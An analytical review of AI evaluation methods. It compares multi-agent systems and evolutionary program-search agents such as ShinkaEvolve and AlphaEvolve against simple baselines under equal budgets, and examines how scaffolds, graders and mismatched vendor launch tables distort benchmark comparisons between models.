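Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory filings while another looks for news. A coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and finished in three turns. A coordinated group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

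The gain on financial tasks can be split in the same way as the gain from debate. Independent agents, which never communicated, scored 57% higher than the single agent, a gain of about 20 points. Agents with a coordinator gained 28 points, so coordination can account for only about 8 of them.

Even those 8 points may not come from an equal budget. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps that each system could take, but not every system used its full allowance. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the centralised groups averaged 27.7 turns and the single agents 7.2.

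From these results, Kim and colleagues derived the rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The rule is tentative. Yang and Shi point out that the statistical effect behind it is no longer significant after a correction for related results, and two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration.

### A customer-service test with a token ceiling

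In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They compared the benchmark's standard agent with a team of three agents built from the same model: a coordinator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that used the tools, and a policy advisor.

All three shared one limit on completion tokens (the tokens a model writes, including hidden reasoning), and a conversation ended when they reached it. The limit was at least five times what the single agent typically wrote in a conversation. The single agent had no limit of its own, but it stayed within the group's limit in every calibration run. Yang and Shi did not count input tokens towards the limit, which also favoured the group, since its agents have to read each other's messages.

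The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task type that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. On average, its success rate was 30.5 percentage points lower. About three quarters of that gap came from conversations that ran out of tokens. With Gemini 3 Flash on telecom support, the single agent solved 91.3% of the tasks and the group solved 10.7%.

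The group lost by 13 and 22 points in the two combinations where the single agent was clearly below 45%, even though the rule predicts that a group will win where the single agent is weak. Without the ceiling, the group still lost one of these by 10 points and tied the other, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent.

Yang and Shi also built a single agent that planned each turn and reviewed its draft, under the same ceiling as the group. On telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the standard agent solved 34.0%, the planning agent 36.0% and the group 12.0%. Planning and reviewing alone therefore don't explain the group's lower score on those tasks.

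But the group's coordinator never saw the definitions of the tools that only the database agent could use, so it often ordered actions that didn't exist or described real ones wrongly. Of its orders to change data, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. Showing the coordinator the definitions raised this to 72% in a trial of 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix. They report this as a deviation from their preregistered plan.

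The budget ceiling makes this one of the stricter comparisons, but the group tested was a poor example of its kind. The results are therefore strong evidence against that group and much weaker evidence against coordinators in general.

### Where several agents have an advantage

When agents hold different evidence, exchanging messages can let them answer questions that voting can't reliably settle. Suppose three agents each know the result of a different coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Each agent alone can only guess, so a vote is right half the time. If they share their results, they can always answer correctly. Two hospitals that aren't allowed to pool their patient records face a similar problem.

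Current models don't necessarily exploit this advantage. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice between four candidates. All five saw the clues that favoured a wrong candidate, while the clues that favoured the right one were divided among them. Debate succeeded in 18.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 samples with a similar token budget and 25% for random guessing. The agents mentioned all of their private clues in only 6% of cases. A single agent that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. When one agent can be given all the evidence, that is the better design.

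When the material is too large for one prompt, a single agent can't read it all at once. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) derives mathematically when several agents should beat one with the same total budget. As long as the messages fit, the best arrangement is a single aggregator that reads every agent's message, because it loses the least information. An aggregator with room for 128,000 tokens can read 2,000-token messages from 64 agents. With more agents, the system needs intermediate aggregators, and each extra layer loses some information.

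Whether extra layers of agents are worthwhile depends on how much information is lost in the messages between them. If three independent agents are each right 52% of the time, a majority vote is right about 53% of the time, so the edge over chance grows from 2 points to 3. But if each message loses more than a third of that edge, the vote is less accurate than a single agent, and over many layers accuracy falls to chance. Shared mistakes reduce the benefit further. Even if a group is more accurate than its members, it must improve faster than a single agent would with the same extra computation to be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations that use the theory's own assumptions, so the predictions still need to be tested with real agents.

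Several agents can also save time. If five agents each read a different company's accounts, they can finish in about a fifth of the time one agent would need. This is a good reason to divide long tasks, but it doesn't favour debate over voting, because independent samples can also run in parallel, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one. The saving depends on hardware that can handle several requests at once. Yang and Shi ran one small model on a laptop that handled one request at a time, and 150 conversations took about 30 hours with the group and under six hours with the single agent.

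*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) is the only study in the *PACE* audit with a positive average. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with many settings of each method, using up to about 20 times the computation of a single call. Computing time was estimated from both the arithmetic and the movement of data in memory. A single call scored 64.3%, the best vote 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested, but voting stopped improving at around ten samples, so a larger vote would probably not have closed the gap.

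The 2.7-point lead over voting is not much larger than noise, since each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked each method's best setting on the same questions they report, which favours methods with more settings to vary. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro, a mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting with equal tokens. That test used a much smaller model and only two layers, and a small model may be worse at merging answers. The advantage therefore needs to be replicated on a strong model, with token counts for every question.

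Another favourable result changes the size of the model as well as the number of agents. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that small models under a coordinator could outperform much larger single models on tasks that rely heavily on tools, even when the large models had the same kind of tool access. A buyer may care about that comparison if the small models are also cheaper in total. But to credit the gain to collaboration, researchers would also have to test one small model with the same tools and the group's whole budget. Most of the benefit came from letting the coordinator reason, and letting the other agents reason helped little or did harm, so a single small agent that reasons could be a strong baseline.

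## Program-search agents against random sampling

A program-search agent writes, tests and rewrites many versions of one program. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), which searches for solutions to science and engineering problems where a computer can score every candidate. Developers of such systems credit much of their success to evolution, in which the agent modifies good programs to produce better ones. The matching baseline is best-of-n, which samples n programs independently and keeps the one that scores highest on the problem.

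### How programs evolve

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The model writes a program that outputs positions and radii. A short checker rejects invalid packings and adds up the radii of the valid ones. The best known sum had been 2.634, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.63586.

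Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe AlphaEvolve's method as a loop that mimics natural selection. Its open-source relatives, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, work in much the same way:

1. An archive holds earlier programs and their scores.
2. The system chooses a parent from the archive, usually favouring high scores, and often adds a few other programs as inspiration.
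3. The model reads these programs and writes a changed version of the parent.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new program, which can then become a parent itself.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so most comparisons use ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, built at the company Sakana AI. It divides the archive into "islands" that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange programs. It also filters out new programs that are nearly identical to old ones, and learns which of several models produces the best changes. In its main parent-selection method, a program's chance of selection is proportional to

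s / (1 + N)

where s rises with the program's score and N is the number of children it already has. Of two programs with equal scores, one with no children is four times as likely to become a parent as one with three.

ShinkaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63598 on the circle problem after 150 programs, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands. Lange and colleagues also tested a version that always started from the initial program and received no feedback. It improved more slowly than the other versions they compared, which is evidence that evolution helps on this problem.

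### Two baselines at $20 per problem

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler searches. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly. Sequential sampling starts with 20 independent programs. For each program in the next round, the prompt also includes three programs from the previous round, with their scores. The search picks these three at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. After ten rounds, it restarts from scratch.

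They ran all three methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Gemini 2.5 models, a budget of $20 per problem and prompts that gave little mathematical advice. The table shows the best result from each search, with AlphaEvolve's for reference.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential samples | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
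| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Distance ratio of 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
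| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Across the nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. It is fair to call sequential sampling "competitive" with ShinkaEvolve, but generous to say the same of independent sampling.

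The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less informative, because its budget is unknown and was probably much larger. On the kissing number, which counts how many equal spheres can touch a central one, AlphaEvolve found 593 and none of the $20 searches exceeded 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to build an arrangement from scratch, at least in their first answers, although extending a known one would work better.

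Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, since running all three methods cost over $70 each time. They did adjust some of its settings in its favour, because it was not competitive with the baselines at its defaults. The counts also differ between versions of the study. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, a 2025 workshop paper by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. A summary by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues (2025) gives seven for the sequential baseline. The exact count therefore means little, but in every version ShinkaEvolve lacks the clear lead that its added complexity should produce.

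The results were similar on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a program-search system designed for such competitions, on six of ten, and both methods would have won five medals. Independent sampling beat AIDE on only two. Both baselines needed an extra step in which the model debugged each program until it ran, because the first drafts almost never ran.

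### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known sum, 2.635. It also includes a suggestion to place circles at the corners and edges, a caution that a regular hexagonal pattern may not be best, and the name of an optimisation package that can compute the radii. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with this prompt, it found its published record in all three runs, compared with one of three when the prompt only stated the problem.

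With only six runs, this difference could be chance. If hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three hinted runs would be among those four one time in five. But the possibility that hints helped still matters for ShinkaEvolve's claim to need only 150 programs. If earlier systems lacked these hints, part of that efficiency could be due to the person who wrote the prompt.

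Giving every method the same hints doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling's from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the hints after watching ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, and that they therefore steer other methods away from errors those methods seldom make. In the workshop version, independent sampling reached ShinkaEvolve's record within 1,000 samples when the prompt included a different hint, a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centres.

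A prompt with minimal advice is safer for comparing search methods. Someone who wants the best packing should use every available hint and publish the hints with the result.

### Changing the problem instead of the search

A person also decides what the program can search over. For example, the uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a combination of waves. The inequality limits how close to zero both can stop taking negative values. Every suitable function gives an upper bound on the constant in that limit, and smaller bounds are better. AlphaEvolve used a formulation from earlier mathematicians that builds the function from a few polynomials, and it searched for their coefficients.

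With that formulation, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed four more polynomials and rescaled them all to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as the original searches had, whichever of the three searches used it.

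Shrinking the search space had the opposite effect. When Gideoni and colleagues banned circles with a radius above 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines stopped at the same sum of radii, 2.514. On the Erdős problem, all three stopped at 0.3824 when the solution was limited to ten steps.

AlphaEvolve's users have described the same dependence on human choices. Georgiev and colleagues, who applied it to 67 problems, noted that a good formulation or a relevant theorem in the prompt can decide whether the search improves a bound or gets stuck. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. The discoveries are still real, but a new mathematical record can't show that evolution was what mattered unless a simpler search has failed on the same formulation.

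### Picking the luckiest scaffold

Program search can also design scaffolds. Each candidate program is a sequence of model calls that answers a question, and it is scored by its accuracy on validation questions. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design a scaffold for the AIME mathematics contest. The winning design has three "experts" that solve the problem, three reviewers that criticise the solutions and an editor that writes the final answer. The team reported that this design clearly outperformed hand-made scaffolds, including majority voting.

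Each candidate's score came from the 30 questions of AIME 2024, asked three times each. A model's answers vary, so these scores contain luck, and a search that keeps the highest of many scores tends to keep a lucky one. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Gideoni and colleagues found that it takes more than 60 repetitions of such a contest to bring the standard deviation of a majority vote's accuracy down to 0.5 points. With three repetitions, it would be about

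0.5 × √(60 / 3) ≈ 2.2 points

The highest validation score among 50 equally good candidates is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Luck alone would therefore add about five points to the winner's score, and that gain would not carry over to the next test.

Gideoni and colleagues compared scaffolds produced by ShinkaEvolve, the older system ADAS and independent sampling, all running on the small model GPT-4.1 nano. All of them lost more than 10 points between validation on AIME 2024 and testing on AIME 2025, while plain majority votes lost only about five. The majority votes had not been selected from many candidates, so their loss is a fair measure of how much harder the 2025 questions were. The rest of the scaffolds' loss is about what would result from selecting candidates that scored well by luck. On AIME 2025, the majority vote beat every scaffold that the searches had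 selected. After ten repetitions, the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were indistinguishable, with a 49% chance that a run of ShinkaEvolve's would score higher.

This contradicts the ShinkaEvolve paper, in which Lange and colleagues took larger gains on the 2025 questions than on the 2023 ones as a sign that the design generalised. The two teams might disagree partly because they set up their votes differently.

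The remedy is to test promising candidates again before choosing. Gideoni and colleagues tested every candidate briefly, then re-tested only the best ones with more repetitions. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing all of them thoroughly. With this method, independent sampling found a scaffold whose performance held up on the test set. It was about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which needs no search.

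Selection can mislead in the same way when the candidates are ordinary programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) re-scored programs for ALE-Bench, a benchmark of optimisation contests, on private tests not used in the search. Two of the four systems studied overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

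### The token price of a tested program

On ten ALE-Bench problems, Gideoni and colleagues let each method write 50 programs, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the problems. Counting programs, like counting calls, ignores the length of the prompts. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, November 2026) repeated this kind of comparison on all 40 problems and counted every token that a search read or wrote, including hidden reasoning and calls that produced no program. Each search used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had 600,000 tokens per problem, worth about four dollars.

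They define the token price of a tested program as

tokens spent / programs tested

Best-of-n tested 96 programs per problem at roughly 6,000 tokens each, while ShinkaEvolve tested 27 at about 22,000 tokens each. Almost half of each ShinkaEvolve rewriting prompt was inspiration programs from the archive, and a fifth of the rewriting calls produced no testable program.

A typical problem requires a program that plans a patrol route for a camera car. The searches used results from five public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. The table gives final scores in the rating points of the contest site AtCoder, averaged over three runs. The token price per program is the budget divided by the number of programs.

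| Search | Score | Programs tested | Tokens per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1426 | 96 | 6,300 |
| ShinkaEvolve (port) | 1402 | 27 | 22,200 |
| Sequential refinement | 1458 | 36 | 16,700 |
| AIDE (reimplemented) | 1429 | 47 | 12,800 |
| Independent refinement | 1560 | 54 | 11,100 |
| FlashEvolve | 1542 | 41 | 14,600 |

Independent refinement is about the simplest way to use feedback. The model writes a program, sees its scores and error messages, and revises it, for six turns in all. Then it starts again from the problem statement, with no memory of the previous attempt. This method beat best-of-n by 133 points and ShinkaEvolve by 158. Sequential refinement, which keeps revising a single line of programs without restarting, did much worse on these five cases, though with 50 public cases the refinement methods' scores were too close to tell apart.

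FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' own system, adds several rules to refinement, such as starting later attempts from the best program so far and switching to a different algorithm when progress stalls. These rules brought no measurable gain over independent refinement. Xu and colleagues registered their predictions before the experiment, and the two main ones concerned FlashEvolve, which led ShinkaEvolve by 140 points and best-of-n by 116. Independent refinement's leads came from the same pre-registered batch and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

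The archive's heavy token use explains only part of ShinkaEvolve's deficit. In an earlier batch, Xu and colleagues doubled its budget to 1.2 million tokens, enough for 47 programs. It still scored 108 points lower than FlashEvolve did with half the tokens and 39 programs. Each new ShinkaEvolve program used more tokens than FlashEvolve's and improved less on the previous one.

Xu and colleagues tested a port of ShinkaEvolve, adapted to their own harness. It used one model instead of choosing among several, as the original can, and a cruder measure of similarity between programs. It also had to write its own starting program, which on one problem took 279,000 tokens, nearly half the budget, and it was still improving when its budget ran out. Lange and colleagues had started their own ALE-Bench runs from the best programs of another agent, ALE-Agent, and improved them by about 2.3% on average.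 The port's result is therefore fair evidence about archive search without a starting program on a budget of about four dollars, but weaker evidence about improving a strong program or running for much longer. Xu and colleagues' port of OpenEvolve did no better, scoring 207 points lower than independent refinement in a separate batch.

### When feedback is worth paying for

Gideoni and colleagues found that random sampling was often enough, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it lost to refinement by a wide margin. These results are compatible if the archive and the feedback are considered separately. Neither study found a clear advantage for an archive over plain sampling. In Xu and colleagues' test, best-of-n scored 24 points higher than ShinkaEvolve, but three runs can only resolve gaps of about 61 points or more. Showing the model how its own latest program had failed did beat plain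 sampling.

How much that helps depends on the problem. A program for the uncertainty inequality can run a numerical optimiser on a handful of coefficients, and any sample that sets this up well reaches the same bound as every other method. Specific feedback is useful for contest programs, which are longer and can break in many places. In ALE-Bench's short contests, a program scores zero if it fails a single hidden case. When Xu and colleagues hid the error messages and case-by-case results, the share of partly failing programs that the model fully repaired on its next turn fell from 52% to 36%. The final scores also fell, but the drop could have been noise.

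This is a better result for feedback than Olausson and colleagues got in 2023, when GPT-4's self-repair barely beat fresh samples. The models have improved since then and the tasks are different, so it is hard to say which change matters more. Refinement's lead is still not universal. With GPT-5.2, independent refinement beat best-of-n on ALE-Bench by 78 points, but with Gemini 3 Flash all five searches finished within 42 points of each other. FlashEvolve's lead over best-of-n was too small to separate from noise on another set of optimisation problems and on ten contests held after Sonnet 4.6's training data ended.

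The best evidence in favour of an archive comes from Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*. They compared their full system with a version that only repeated the initial prompt and program, using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. The full system did better on average over three runs, and on a problem with 32 circles it was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve's result. But they compared the versions by number of evaluations, and the full system probably used more tokens per program because its prompts also contained the parent's ancestors and several inspiration programs. Lange and colleagues' test, in which returning to the initial program did worst, also leaves open whether extra tokens explain the difference. A small model may also need examples to build on, while Gemini 2.5 Pro can do without them. Running both versions on both models with equal tokens would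 test both explanations.

Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems to see where the improvements came from. About 30% of the lines that the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The final program was typically only four to six generations away from the starting one, so most of the budget went into branches that did not lead to it. They also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only the numbers in them with a standard optimiser, using 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the full 100-step run. The optimiser started from code that evolution had already produced, so the early steps may have been valuable. Developers should have to show that rewriting by a language model beats ordinary tuning in the later steps.

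Some of the people behind these systems have helped produce the evidence for simple baselines. Sebastian Risi, a co-author of the study of simple baselines, works at Sakana AI, where Gideoni interned during part of the project, and Robert Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs. Gideoni and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper on proving open theorems, by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AlphaEvolve. In that paper, a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment, which makes it less likely that the baselines keep up only because $20 is too little for evolution to help.

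### Baselines that a model writes

Authors often leave out simple baselines because building good ones takes time. A language model can now do much of that work. The study by Ellington and colleagues from October 2026, which had Claude Opus 5 write baselines for 36 published deep-learning methods, measured each baseline's strength as

(baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial)

where "trivial" is the score of a fixed rule, such as always predicting the commonest category. This is the floor correction with the published score in place of a perfect one. If the trivial rule scores 50%, the published method 90% and the new baseline 88%, the strength is 38 / 40, or 95%.

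For each study, the model received the data and wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes without a GPU or any pretrained model. Ellington and colleagues repeated this five times and took the median. The median baseline recovered 95.5% of the published method's gain over the trivial rule, and the mean was 85.7%. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the median.

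Some of these baselines are only loosely "simple", since 47 of the 157 working scripts used a neural network library. The documentation provided to the model also leaked the published score for most tasks, though not the test answers. And Ellington and colleagues used the published scores instead of re-running each method on the same budget. A baseline that scores a few points below or slightly above a published result is therefore a reason to look more closely at the paper, but not enough to judge it.

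The model could have seen some of the 36 papers during its own training, but memory alone doesn't seem to explain the results. On nine tasks, four of which were also among the 36, the median strength was 88% with the full paper and data, and fell to 17% when Ellington and colleagues withheld the training data.

Evolutionary search can also produce such baselines. *EVIL Baseline* describes using it to write short, readable programs for three kinds of scientific inference, for less than $1 in model fees. The programs were competitive with leading deep-learning models and ran orders of magnitude faster.

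In six of the 36 studies, Ellington and colleagues' simple baselines, which a reviewer could build in an afternoon, recovered less than half of the published gain. All six studies gave the model raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates instead of tables of prepared features, but the baselines did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of input.

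## How unequal scaffolds understate or overstate a model

A weak baseline makes a new agent look better than it is. A weak scaffold also distorts comparisons, because it makes the model inside it look less capable than it is, an error known as under-elicitation. If a rival model then runs in a better scaffold, its higher score can be mistaken for progress in models when part of the difference comes from the software around them.

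### The CORE-Bench episode

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code of a published paper from computer science, medicine or social science. The agent must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In November 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's standard scaffold for this benchmark. Opus 4.5 looked worse than the older Opus 4.1, solving 42.2% of the tasks compared with 51.1%.

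The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and told the team it did far better. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) describes the three days of checks that followed. Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code under automatic grading and 95.5% after the team corrected the grading by hand.

The grader had been too strict. When the team built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the results. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Some other tasks had more than one valid reading. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and dropped a ninth, which needed a dataset that is no longer online. Nobody had noticed these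 faults while the best agents scored around 20%.

The total increase splits into a scaffold part and a grading part:

95.5 − 42.2 = (77.8 − 42.2) + (95.5 − 77.8)

53.3 = 35.6 + 17.7

On this count, the scaffold accounts for two thirds of the increase. But Kapoor describes regrading only the Claude Code run, and the old grader may have wrongly rejected some of CORE-Agent's answers too. If CORE-Agent had also been right on all eight tasks, its corrected score would be around 60% and the scaffold's share about 35 points. If it had been right on none, the scaffold's share would be more than 50 points. In either case, the scaffold mattered more than the grading.

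A bigger budget can't explain the gain with Claude Code. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* lists that run at $87 and the CORE-Agent run at $169, both without cache discounts. It also lists results for three other Claude models in both scaffolds.

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 |
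| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 |

Four of the six pairs of models reverse order between the two columns. Each score comes from a single run on 45 tasks and has a standard error of about seven points, so Opus 4.1's drop could be noise, but Opus 4.5's jump is far too large to be noise.

Kapoor's team doesn't know the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. Another possibility is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, hold back stronger ones.

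The team declared the benchmark solved after an agent's hand-corrected score passed 80%, the point at which the team had planned to open a private second set of papers. The benchmark tests a fairly narrow task, because the team left out papers whose code took more than 45 minutes to run, and an agent has to reproduce only some of each paper's results.

### A tie on METR's tasks

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no such jump. METR had already measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in the plain ReAct loop and of GPT-5 in Triframe, where several model calls propose each action and others rate the proposals. It then repeated the measurements in the two developers' commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

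METR repeatedly resampled its tasks at random and counted how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR looked for ways it might have handicapped the commercial scaffolds. It rescored correct answers that its grader had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the result. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might suit Codex better. Claude Code and Codex are also built for people who check in on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

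METR's tie suggests that Claude Code may not be exceptional for Opus 4.5 and that CORE-Agent was a bad fit. This is supported a little by the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, where the model scored only 33.3% on CORE-Bench in the team's general-purpose scaffold. Both of the team's scaffolds use the smolagents library, which might be part of the problem. But METR's tasks are different, so testing this explanation would require running Opus 4.5 in a plain loop on CORE-Bench.

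### Measuring the effect across models

Until recently, there was little data for separating the effects of models from those of scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that, before the Princeton team ran its own tests, only two of its nine benchmarks had been run with four or more of its listed models in the same scaffold.

Even a shared scaffold can put one model at a disadvantage without anyone noticing. For example, OpenAI removed a setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds that relied on it. Prompts can also put a model at a disadvantage. The prompt for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it was uncertain whether it had found enough information.

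Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, used the leaderboard's results for 18 models to estimate how much scaffolds matter. They first converted each accuracy p to

ln(p / (1 − p))

which stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. They then fitted a regression that predicts this value from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price. It explained about 52% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of variables. Finally they added either the identity of the model or the identity of the scaffold, and the scaffold improved the fit more.

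This doesn't mean scaffolds generally matter more than models. The regression holds price fixed, which removes part of the difference between models because strong models tend to cost more. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit a scaffold's effect to that benchmark, while each model gets a single effect across all benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues add that their results depend on the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, which is their usual point of comparison, and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Bulut, who attributed 81% of the variance in ability on SWE-bench Verified to the model, was asking a different question about a different set of systems.

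Their results on rankings are easier to interpret. On SciCode, the models ranked in much the same order across scaffolds. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, two models kept their order only about 58% of the time when the scaffold changed, little better than chance. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

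Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on the same questions in three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a trio of planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for stronger models. But on the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, at 28 points.

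The size of that gap is uncertain. A software fault crashed many of Opus 4.7's runs in the two planning scaffolds, and when Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap was 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. For GPT-5.5, the three scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

### The launch tables of September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models and published tables comparing them with rivals. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the companies reported scores of 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) points out that these scores did not come from one controlled experiment, although they look like four places on one leaderboard.

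The companies mostly copy their rivals' scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards. Copying a score can be fairer than testing a rival's model in an unfamiliar set-up, as Marie notes, but only if the conditions match. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, a gap too large to be explained by the model itself.

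Effort settings can differ too. The table on Meta's *Muse Spark* page compares Muse Spark 1.3 at "max" effort with version 1.2 at "xhigh", so any improvement could come from the newer model, the different setting or both. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that customers could not yet use the "max" setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports each model's highest score across effort levels.

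The clearest case of mixed scaffolds is OpenAI's row for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold, with two settings changed.

OpenAI had described the effect of such changes five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. ChatGPT and Codex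 already use both settings.

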